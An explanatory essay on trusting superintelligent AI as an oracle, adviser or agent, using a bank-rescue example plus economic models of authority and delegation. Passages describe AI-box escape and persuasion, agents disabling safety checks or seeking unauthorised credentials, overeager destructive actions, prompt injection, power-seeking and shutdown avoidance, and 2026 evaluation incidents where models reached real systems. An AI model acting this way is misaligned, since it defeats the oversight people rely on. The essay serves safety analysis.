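# Trusting a superintelligent system with power: one that only advises compared with one that acts independently

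## Oracles, advisers and agents: the basic distinction

People can ask a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) questions and decide for themselves what to do with the answers, or they can give it a task and leave it to carry the task out. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how much safer the first approach is. Most of that argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

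The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain, and many writers start from this definition. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but is not a superintelligence, because it lacks this breadth. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such a system a "savant". *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a higher bar than Bostrom did. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Even that system could not play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games for any computer to search.

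These definitions are about ability. They leave open what people let the system do, and an invented case makes the options easier to see.

Suppose depositors are withdrawing their money from a bank, and finance ministry officials have a superintelligent system. In the first version of this case, they ask it, "Will this bank fail?" The system returns a probability, perhaps with reasons. It has no network connection and no access to any account. Such a system is an **oracle**, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions.

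In the second version, the officials ask what they should do. The system proposes a rescue plan that covers which deposits to guarantee, which loans to sell and what terms to offer bondholders. It is now an **adviser**, meaning an oracle whose answers include recommendations or plans that people may follow. The officials have changed only their question, without connecting the system to anything new, and they can still decide not to use the plan.

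In the third version, the ministry gives the system a mandate and the credentials to make payments. The system moves the money and negotiates with creditors itself, making a new offer when a creditor refuses one. This system is an **agent**, an AI that chooses steps in the world and carries them out itself. In every version, the officials are the **overseer**, the person or body that questions, checks or approves what the system does. The overseer may well be less capable than the system.

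A system is **misaligned** if it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. For example, it might produce whatever forecasts officials like to hear because its training happened to reward approval instead of accuracy. Misalignment is different from error, such as a forecast that fails because the ministry supplied false accounts. It is also different from misuse, such as an official using a correct forecast to bet against the bank's shares.

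### The 2012 paper on oracles

If a superintelligence that acts in the world is dangerous, people could instead build one that only talks. The discussion site LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page credits Bostrom with the name "oracle" for such a system. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI free to act, but still dangerous. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls oracles "not particularly safe" but "strictly safer than general AIs".

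An oracle may be unsafe because it must communicate with people, and a superintelligent system that can do that can try to persuade them. The companion paper's main worry is that it would talk its keepers into giving it more access. As evidence, the paper cites a set of games that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played around 2002. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, and another person played a gatekeeper who stood to earn ten dollars by keeping it there. The gatekeeper let him out in three of the five games. Five games with ten dollars at stake are weak evidence of how a ministry would behave, but they do suggest that a person of human intelligence can sometimes talk their way out using argument alone. The paper adds two dangers that don't depend on the system persuading anyone to release it. The system could hand over useful technology with a hidden flaw, or the economy could come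 to depend on it so heavily that nobody dares switch it off.

Part of the reason for calling an oracle "strictly safer" is physical. A machine with no manipulators and no factory cannot carry out the large class of escapes that depend on building something.

The other part of the argument concerns values. Suppose that libertarians, communists and several religious groups each want to build a safe autonomous AI. Each group would have to build most of its values into its AI, and the resulting systems would differ greatly. If they wanted a safe oracle instead, they would all want the same system, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Describing that system takes far less detail than describing a whole morality, so the companion paper concludes that a safe oracle is much easier to specify. It puts the gap at "many orders of magnitude" but cautions against taking the estimate too literally.

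This argument fits the first version of the bank case well, because depositors, taxpayers and bondholders want different outcomes but can agree on what an accurate forecast is. It fits the second version less well, because a rescue plan has to settle who loses money. According to LessWrong's page, a classification by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey, separates the two for much the same reason. In that classification, a system that answers "what ought we to do?" would need a full specification of human values. That seems too strong, because the ministry can put its priorities into the question, for example by asking for the cheapest plan that protects every small depositor. But it cannot list everything else it cares about, and a plan may damage something the question left out.

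The 2012 work also proposed controls to add on top of the box, and the strictest again suits a plain oracle better than an adviser. It allows the system to reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so persuading anyone would take much longer. An oracle could still give the forecast about the bank, but an adviser could not explain a rescue plan. Other controls suit both kinds of system. Operators can reset the system after each run so that it cannot carry a long scheme from one question to the next. They can also put the same question to several differently built oracles that have no contact with each other, so that a lie succeeds only if all of them happen to tell the same one.

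Writers still cite the paper for its warning that isolating an oracle guarantees little if the system is misaligned. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats this warning and adds that any real system has limited computing resources, so somebody has to choose which users it serves.

### Bostrom's four types

Two years later Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) placed the oracle in a list of four types, which he called castes.

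| Type | What it may do | In the bank case |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answer questions and nothing else | Estimates the chance that the bank fails |
| Genie | Carry out one high-level command, then wait for the next | Receives the order "stop the run on this bank", does so, and waits |
| Sovereign | Act on its own in the world, possibly towards long-range aims | Keeps the country's banks solvent for years without further orders |
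| Tool | Do the work of ordinary software, with no design for pursuing goals | Scores the possible rescues and displays the ranking |

Genies and sovereigns are both agents, and they differ little, since a genie could spend years carrying out a sufficiently broad command. A sovereign also need not be as grand as the name suggests. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book, that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as one.

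The first three types differ from one another in what the system may do, while a tool differs from them in how it works inside. Whether anyone could build a very powerful AI that way is disputed. Holden Karnofsky started the discussion of "tool AI" in 2012, using a route-planning program as his example, though Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014) notes that he was probably not the first to describe such a system. To sort out the overlap between the types, Grace suggests two separate scales, one for how far a system acts on a set of preferences and one for how far people keep an ongoing say in what it does.

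Bostrom did not think the types differed in what they could ultimately achieve, because each can more or less imitate the others. If a clerk asks an oracle "what should I do next?", follows the answer, and asks again, the two together act as a slow genie. A genie ordered to answer one question and affect nothing else is in effect an oracle, and the alignment reference site Arbital's *Oracle* page classes oracles as a subtype of genie. The types do differ in the means of control they offer. A genie can, for example, have a preview function that describes what it is about to do. But Bostrom saw little sense in building a genie and then tightly confining it, since people who want that much containment could ask for blueprints instead.

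He also doubted that the types can be ranked simply from safe to dangerous. A system that does whatever it is asked is only as safe as the person who controls it. For example, a minister who wants to ruin a rival's bank can get excellent advice on how to do it from an oracle that works perfectly.

### Cases between the types

If the types can imitate one another, real systems will often fall between them. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) offers a way to place these systems. In theoretical computer science, the paper's field, an oracle is a black box that a program can query, and the paper calls an oracle "agentic" if it has either of two capabilities. The first is goal-directed control, which means the system breaks a goal into parts, judges its own intermediate results, revises its plan and decides when to stop. The second is access to an environment such as files, databases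 or the web, which may be read-only or may include the power to change things. This makes "agentic" broader than "agent" as defined above, because it includes a system that plans its own analysis of the bank's accounts, works on them for an hour and then prints a probability, without changing anything outside itself. The second capability matters more to the question of power.

A question-answering system that searches live websites before it replies can affect the world through its searches as well as its answers, though the searches are a narrow channel. Most people would call such a system an oracle, and its access looks read-only, but each search sends a message to somebody else's computer. The operator of a news service could infer from repeated queries about one bank's solvency that somebody is worried. A program that can fetch a web page can often submit a form as well.

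The distinction is harder to draw when the system's answer is code. Suppose the officials ask for a program that will move all insured deposits to a healthy bank overnight. The system prints several thousand lines, and an official runs them without reading them. Although a person formally acted on the system's answer, the system chose every transfer, and no human knew what the transfers were. The system still differs from a full agent because, once the program is running, it cannot see that a payment has bounced and try another route. If the code sends its results back to the system and runs whatever the system produces next, that difference disappears, and the ministry has built an agent, perhaps without meaning to.

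A plan that people follow to the letter is a little closer to advice. The system still chooses every step, but a person can read each one and refuse it. The value of that check depends on whether the person understands the step and has time to think about it. An agent that displays each payment and waits for approval is almost equivalent, because an official who approves sixty payments in a row is doing much the same job as one who types in sixty payments from a list.

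Turning an adviser into an agent takes little engineering. Current systems are built around large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A **scaffold** is ordinary program code around a model that feeds it questions and acts on its outputs. Depending on the scaffold, an output can call a predefined function, run as code, move a mouse pointer or steer a robot, according to the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A line of text that names an account and an amount is a recommendation if it appears on a screen, and a payment if the scaffold passes it to the payment system. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but nothing can "unfilter" a financial transaction that has gone through.

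As of December 2026, the same models both answer questions and act as agents. A person can ask one for advice in a chat window and then start it in a scaffold that lets it edit files, browse the web and send messages. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) takes the wide use of agents such as Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, as a sign that superintelligence may at some point become possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pictures superintelligence as many models that use computers and finish weeks-long tasks unsupervised. Agents already do large pieces of work. Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But the same model may behave differently as an adviser and as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that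 a test question describes a dilemma in a few sentences and makes the moral issue plain, while an agent gets a mass of raw documents and chat messages and acts through many small steps that may each look harmless. A ministry that tested its system only by asking what it would do with the bank's money would therefore learn rather little about how the system would act once it controlled that money.

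## What is handed over: the right to decide, control of the decision, and trust

The ministry in the bank case could lose control of the rescue even if its system had no access to any accounts. Suppose only the minister can legally approve a rescue, but the minister approves whatever plan the system proposes because nobody at the ministry can improve on it. The minister would keep the right to decide, but the system would determine what happens to the bank. Whether a misaligned system could also wreck the bank is a separate question, which depends on what accounts and networks it can reach and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it.

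"Giving an AI power" can mean giving it the right to decide, control over what people decide, or the opportunity to do grave harm. A ministry can give an AI one of these without giving it another.

### Formal and real authority

The distinction between holding the right to make a decision and controlling it comes from the economics of firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide **formal authority** and effective control over decisions **real authority**. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send them.

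Aghion and Tirole attribute this to who holds the information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less about the options is likely to replace a decent proposal with a worse one. So if the two want roughly similar things, even a boss who is neither lazy nor weak does best to approve the proposal.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates, and some of the projects are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The boss's favourite project is worth B to the boss. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the boss on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If the boss keeps formal authority, an informed boss picks the best project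 and an uninformed boss signs the subordinate's proposal, if there is one. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the boss can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If the subordinate has the right to decide instead, the boss can expect eαB + (1 − e)EB. Holding both parties' efforts fixed, the right to decide is worth the difference between the two payoffs, Ee(1 − α)B, which falls to zero as E does. Formal authority makes a difference only when both parties understand the options and disagree about them.

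The right to overrule the system can be worth very little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 1, the ministry's officials understand the options in 5% of cases, the system understands them in 95%, and α is 0.8. The officials then choose for themselves 5% of the time, and the system's proposal goes through about 90% of the time. The right to overrule the system is worth 0.0095, or about 1% of the value of a perfect choice. If the system improves and the officials don't, that figure never rises above 0.01. This is the basic reason to doubt that requiring human approval keeps humans in control.

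Ordinary pressures such as overload and urgency lower E. A boss with too many subordinates has little time to learn about each one's work. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss who must decide quickly makes only a cursory check, or none at all if the boss's and subordinate's interests agree closely enough. A bank run is urgent, and a system that can draft rescue plans for two hundred banks in an afternoon also overloads whoever has to check them.

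Real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often the boss overrules the subordinate is misleading if the subordinate has learned not to propose what the boss would refuse. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom outsiders try to win over. If the bondholders' lawyers start writing their submissions for the system rather than the minister, they have probably worked out that the system controls the rescue.

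According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a person's approval is meaningful only if they can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise the approval risks becoming ceremonial, and the person who signs may take the blame for outcomes that nobody in that position could have controlled. Asking the system to explain itself may not fix this, because explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

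The vendor of the ministry's AI system may also hold some of the real authority. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that an organisation that buys an AI system can change the instructions it gives the system but not the values the vendor trained into it. Park gave 20 two-option business decisions to two versions of a Llama model from Meta, one from before that training and one from after. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to do so. In a separate ranking task, the training also changed which stakeholders the model put first. In the bank case, then, the vendor could have tilted the rescue towards depositors or bondholders before the minister had heard of the bank's troubles.

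### Decision handoff and trust handoff

Writers on AI safety use a pair of terms that only partly overlaps with the economists' pair. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a **decision handoff**, people let an AI settle decisions in practice, even if a human still signs them. In a **trust handoff**, people put an AI in a position where it could do grave harm if it chose to.

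People can hand over decisions or trust on a small scale. A programmer who gives an AI a goal and presses a key to accept each suggestion unless it is obviously absurd has handed over the decisions about how the program is built. If an AI writes most of a program and the programmer could not spot a deliberately planted security hole, the programmer has handed over trust.

AI 2027 describes a large-scale decision handoff late in one of its branches. An American superintelligence negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the human committee that oversees it raises no objection. The committee could object, but each time it did so in the past, the system patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the committee changed its mind. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom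 will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier.

The king has formal authority and the vizier has real authority, so a decision handoff is roughly a transfer of real authority. Trust handoff has no counterpart in Aghion and Tirole's basic model, because they assume that the subordinate's favourite project may disappoint the boss but never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing.

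Either handoff can happen without the other, at least in principle. The ministry would hand over trust without decisions if it let its system maintain the software of the national payment network, because the system would make no policy but could stop every payment in the country. Handing over decisions without trust would mean letting a system settle every important question while other AIs and human monitors watched it so closely that it could not seize anything. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine on a large scale, and expects decisions to be handed over somewhat later than trust, perhaps much later.

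The 2012 proposals to isolate an oracle restrict what the system can reach, so they limit the trust that people place in it. They do very little about control of decisions, because even a perfectly isolated system can, like a vizier, steer them through its advice.

The two handoffs also raise different worries. Kokotajlo imagines a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board, push rivals off it and become impossible to fire. Another would do none of that and would obey every order, but has a different philosophy and a bigger appetite for risk, and would take the organisation in a direction the board never intended. Honesty and obedience may be enough for a trust handoff, but a decision handoff also requires good judgement and similar aims. Kokotajlo guesses, without much confidence, that most leaders will hand over trust too early and decisions too late.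 They would then risk a takeover while human approval still slowed useful work.

### Objections to the terms

Onni, one of several readers who objected in comments beneath the draft, called both terms slippery. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and the shareholders spend little time watching them, but Onni thought it would be odd to conclude that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to the workforce. A person who says "we should never hand over trust" and a person who says "it is inevitable" may therefore not disagree, because neither has said where the line is. Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether power sits with one AI or with many competing ones. Kokotajlo liked the analogy, admitted to some dissatisfaction with the terms, and asked for alternatives.

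The objection seems right about "AIs" as a class, since humanity's handover of trust to AI probably can't be given a date. It seems much weaker about a named system and a named harm. An auditor can investigate, for example, whether a particular system, with the credentials it has, could empty the deposit insurance fund before anyone could stop it. In any case, both handoffs are matters of degree, as Kokotajlo says. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats a related term, "full deference", the same way. The term means that people have no control that would hold against a badly misaligned AI and also trust the AI for everything, and each of these can vary continuously.

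A friendlier comment raises a harder problem for anyone who hopes to stay safe by only taking advice from an AI. It describes a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI's briefings and analyses. The commenter calls this "epistemic handoff" and suspects that it is effectively decision handoff.

A system that only advises may still control the decision, but not always. If two presidents with different priorities would read the same briefing on a failing bank, and one would rescue the bank while the other would let it fail, the president still contributes something. If the same president would decide differently after reading a second briefing, equally accurate but stressing different facts, then whoever chose the facts controls at least part of the decision. Both can be true at once, and for most human leaders and their staff they probably are. With a superintelligent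 adviser, the effect of choosing the facts could be much larger, because nobody else in the room may know what the briefing left out. People may also rely on such briefings more over time.

### Advice against delegation: a model with numbers

If people can hand over so much by taking advice, what do they gain by keeping the decision? Economists have a standard model for this. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a well-informed adviser with different aims will reveal, and Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared taking such advice with letting the adviser decide. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, apply the simplest version of the model to a treasury that sets a budget on the advice of the agency that will spend it, a situation fairly similar to the bank case.

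Suppose the officials must choose the size of a rescue, on a scale where 0 is the smallest sum that could be right and 1 is the largest. The right size is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale, and only the system knows it. The officials' loss is the square of their error, so an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 and an error of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16. The system's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen size and the size it prefers, which is higher than the right one by an amount b, its bias. Both sides know b.

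Officials who decide alone should choose 0.5, and their average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If they delegate, the system always overshoots by b, so the loss is b², or 0.010 when b = 0.1.

Advice would beat both if the officials could ask the system for the right size and rely on its answer, but they can't rely on an exact figure. If they believed its exact figures, the system would do best to report one that was 0.1 too high. The officials know this and would subtract 0.1, so the system would add 0.2 instead, and its exact figures would no longer tell them the right size. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) makes the general point that, in a setting like this, any misalignment gives the person in charge a reason to override the recommendation.

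Less precise statements can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. At b = 0.1, the system can send two distinguishable messages, "small" when the right size is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above. The officials respond with the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right size is exactly 0.3, the system prefers 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below that point it does better by sending "small", and above it by sending "large", so it has no reason to lie. The "small" interval is shorter, and therefore more informative, because "small" is more believable from a system that favours big rescues.

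With N messages, the average loss from advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the officials would lose if the messages split the scale into N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss from unequal intervals, since each has to be 4b longer than the one below it. A large bias therefore allows few intervals. Two messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and N only if it is below 1/(2N(N − 1)).

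| Bias b | Most messages possible | Loss with the best advice | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At a bias of b = 0.1, the loss from advice is about three times the loss from delegation. At b = 0.3, advice can no longer carry any information, and deciding alone gives a smaller loss (0.083) than delegating (0.090). These two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.289, where b² equals 1/12. Below that, delegation is always the best option. When advice carries any information, N is at least 2, so the second term of the formula is at least b², which is the loss from delegation, and the first term adds to it.

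If the officials delegate, their only loss comes from the system's bias. If they take advice instead, they remove the bias on average but never learn the right size precisely, which causes a larger loss. When the bias, b, is small, the loss from advice is roughly b/3 and the loss from delegation is b², so halving the bias halves the loss from advice but quarters the loss from delegation. At b = 0.01, the loss from advice is about 33 times as large.

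Dessein found that, in general, a boss should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the boss's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that the veto result fails in a different and reasonable model.

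On its face, this argument favors letting a superintelligence act. Officials are far more uncertain than such a system, and if its developers have made its bias small, limiting it to advice wastes most of what it knows. But the argument depends on several assumptions, each of which is more doubtful for a superintelligence.

### A known and bounded bias

In the model, the officials know b exactly, but nobody can currently measure an advanced AI's bias that precisely. Because the loss from delegating grows with the square of the bias, this uncertainty raises the expected loss. Suppose the officials think there is a 90% chance that b is 0.05 and a 10% chance that it is 1. The average bias is 0.145, and delegating to a system with exactly that bias would produce a loss of about 0.021. But the expected loss from delegating to this system is 0.102, nearly all of it from the unlikely case, which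 is worse than deciding alone.

Advice is better here because officials who respond to messages only with 0.15 or 0.65 will never choose another number, whatever the system's aims, while an agent with the ministry's credentials can choose any number. This is perhaps the strongest argument for advisers within the model, although a persuasive system might talk the officials into a third response.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that Dessein's result does not always hold when only the adviser knows how far interests diverge. Communication may then become more informative, and either arrangement can be better. In their laboratory test of such a case, a manager had to pick one of three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the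 worker's favourite gave the worker 120 points and the manager 10. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. Managers often kept the decision for themselves.

Laboratory games with human players are weak evidence about a superintelligence, whose honesty would depend on its training. The workers' behaviour is still worrying, because a system that behaved like them would build up an excellent record of truthful advice. That record would be little evidence of how the system would act in the one situation where its aims differed from the ministry's.

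The officials can also delegate partially, by letting the system choose any rescue up to a limit. If they know the bias b, the best limit is 1 − b. At b = 0.3 the system may then spend up to 0.7, and the average loss falls to 0.054, well below the loss from deciding alone. In the experiment, managers who delegated did something similar, barring more projects as conflict became more likely. A limit also contains the damage from an unforeseen bias as long as the limit holds, but a limit on cash may not hold for long against a very capable system that can also issue guarantees.

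### Losses that are not catastrophic

A squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 is a mild failure, and the failures in Aghion and Tirole's model are milder still. In their model, an uninformed boss approves the subordinate's favourite project because it is good for the boss on average. In a footnote, they set aside cases where a subordinate with formal authority could impose very bad decisions, which are the cases people worry about with a misaligned superintelligence. If a plan has a 999 in 1,000 chance of gaining 1 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000, its average value is about −9, and officials who cannot tell which outcome to expect should refuse to approve it.

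Refusing also gives them some leverage. In another footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who knows only that one of the options is ruinous. The boss can refuse to sign until the subordinate rules that option out, which makes formal authority worth something again even though the boss still cannot tell which plan is best. But this works only with what economists call hard information, which the boss can verify on receiving it.

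Crawford and Sobel's adviser can only make statements that nobody can check. If the system could prove what the right size was, the officials would choose it, and they would lose nothing by relying on advice, however biased the system was. The advantage of delegation over advice therefore depends heavily on how many of a superintelligence's answers its overseers can check.

### Authority that people can take back

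The model describes a single decision, but in practice a ministry delegates for a while and expects to be able to stop. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can step in afterwards, but loses something by doing so. For example, a legislature can impeach a president, and shareholders can replace a board through a takeover. The boss steps in only when they would lose more by leaving things alone than by intervening, so if intervening would mean a large loss, they put up with a good deal of bad management.

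An agent's own actions can make it harder to take back the power it was given. A system that runs the bank rescue for two years will have rewritten contracts and software in ways that only it understands, even if it has no plan to entrench itself. If it is misaligned and has such a plan, taking back power may become impossible. The model cannot represent this, because in it the boss's position is the same after a bad decision as before.

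Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe permanent disempowerment as a sequence in which people transfer important authority to AI, gradually lose their ability to steer events, and then lose any realistic means of getting it back. In their account, delegation alone does not lead to that last stage as long as people keep effective rights to decide, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* treats a return of decisions to humans as likely enough that societies shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions in the meantime. For the ministry, that would mean keeping some officials who can run a bank rescue themselves. A minister who had let them all go could still cancel the system's mandate, but would have nobody to take over the work.

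## What changes when the system carries out the plan itself

In the third version of the bank case, the ministry lets the system run the rescue itself. The plan may be identical to the one the system would have proposed as an adviser, but its faults now take effect through the system's own actions instead of the ministry's.

### What execution adds to advice

When the system carries out the plan itself, no person reviews its choices before they take effect. When it only advises, officials who rarely understand the options won't improve many plans, but they can stop an absurd one. An official who knows nothing about mortgages may notice that the proposed buyer of the bank's loans went bankrupt last year. If the agent sells the loans itself, nobody at the ministry sees the buyer's name until the sale has gone through.

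An agent also acts faster than people can. Depositors can empty their accounts by phone in the middle of the night, and an agent can respond within seconds, which is a large part of why the ministry would want one. But people don't notice problems any faster. If the staff need an hour to spot a problem and cut off access, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day will have taken about 400 more by then.

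Because an agent takes so many actions, even a low error rate can produce frequent errors. Suppose the system makes one serious error in every 1,000 decisions in either role. As an adviser giving 20 recommendations a day, it makes a serious error about once every 50 days, and the officials may catch it. As an agent taking 10,000 actions a day, it makes ten a day. To get back to one every 50 days, it would have to err only once in 500,000 actions. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's risk, because a single payment usually matters less than a recommendation about the whole rescue. But one system's errors tend to cluster. If it has misread the rule on which deposits the state insures, it may go months without a serious error and then make thousands in a morning.

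An agent also adjusts to what happens, whereas an adviser's plan stays the same until somebody asks for a new one. This is useful, but an agent may treat a safeguard like any other obstacle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose command failed a safety check, and which tried again with the check turned off. Another agent lacked permission for a step and searched for other credentials to use. An agent at the ministry might respond to a rejected payment of 50 million by sending ten payments of 5 million, even though nobody had asked it to get round the limit.

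An agent can also cause side effects that nobody asked about. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. If the ministry's agent were told to protect small depositors, it might freeze every business account at the bank, and thousands of people would not get their wages. An adviser could propose the same freeze, but somebody would have to order it before it happened.

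The access that the agent needs for its task can also be used for other purposes. For example, credentials for paying depositors can be used to pay anyone. A misaligned system could exploit this access, and so could an outsider who hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. If a creditor hid such instructions in a legal filing, an adviser that followed them would give bad advice, while an agent might send the creditor money.

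Finally, some actions can't be undone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, classify executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. They want stricter controls on irreversible actions. A payment is just as final when an official makes it, but advice stays reversible until somebody acts on it, which gives the ministry a chance to change its mind.

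### The argument that agents seek resources

Most of these problems would arise even with a system that wanted exactly what the ministry wanted. An older argument concerns systems that don't. It holds that an agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to keep its access and to gain resources. Its best-known versions are by Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012), and its usual name is **instrumental convergence**, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means. Applied to the bank, it has six premises:

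1. The agent has a goal that reaches well into the future, such as keeping the country's banks solvent.
2. It will do better at that goal if it keeps running, keeps its credentials, and has more money and information.
3. The same holds for nearly every other long-term goal it might have instead, including goals that nobody intended.
4. A competent agent does what serves its goal, so it will tend to pursue these things.
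5. Developers can't be confident, before they deploy the agent, that training has removed this tendency.
6. A superintelligent agent that tried to gain control would be likely to succeed, at people's expense.

The second and third premises are the least controversial. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to explain why. A switched-off agent has exactly one future. An agent that stays on can usually have that same future by doing nothing, and it can also choose others. Free information is similar, since the agent can always ignore it.

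The fourth premise is harder to defend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help most agents reach their goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent can have a use for the deposit insurance fund without taking it.

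Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. It works by reassigning an agent's values in every possible way. In a much simplified version, the agent can settle permanently into any one of four states, one of which is being switched off. If it values one state more than the rest, then in three quarters of the possible reassignments the highest value goes to a state in which the agent is still running. With 100 states, the share is 99%. In this sense, avoiding shutdown is best for "most" goals.

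Thorstad replies that agents don't get their goals by shuffling values among outcomes. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most reassignments of the values favour crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there voluntarily. If they would, adding such a network would be an easy remedy for the danger. If they would instead recognise that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

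This seems to be a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It weakens the informal argument less, because that argument depends on how useful access is, not on how many states there are. Thorstad objects to the informal argument because a mildly misaligned system need not be dangerous. For example, a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. He also doubts the fifth premise, because language models understand human morality rather well. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

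Tarsney is more sympathetic to the argument but thinks it is often of little use for prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes for the banking system. One set of powers lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another set lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is happy with any other will take the first set, which lets it rule out the bad outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest will take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Neither set is clearly "more power", so the ministry can't predict which one an agent would choose just from knowing that it seeks power.

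The difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power would serve nearly every goal. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict little about agents in a world where even the strongest face many rivals, and more about agents that could plausibly outdo everyone else. It would predict little about a bank-rescue agent of roughly human ability, surrounded by courts, auditors and a central bank, but it might predict more about a superintelligence. Even then, Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and allows that it could decide not to seek more power if doing so had serious drawbacks or if its prospects were already good.

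Sienicki and Sienicki also treat resource-seeking as dependent on the system and its constraints, not as inevitable. The theory doesn't support a much stronger claim. It gives the ministry good reason to check whether its agent collects access it doesn't need, but no reliable estimate of how likely the agent is to try to take over.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 agents sought access that nobody had given them, though they did so to finish their assigned tasks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and analysed the first three in detail. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left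 it connected.

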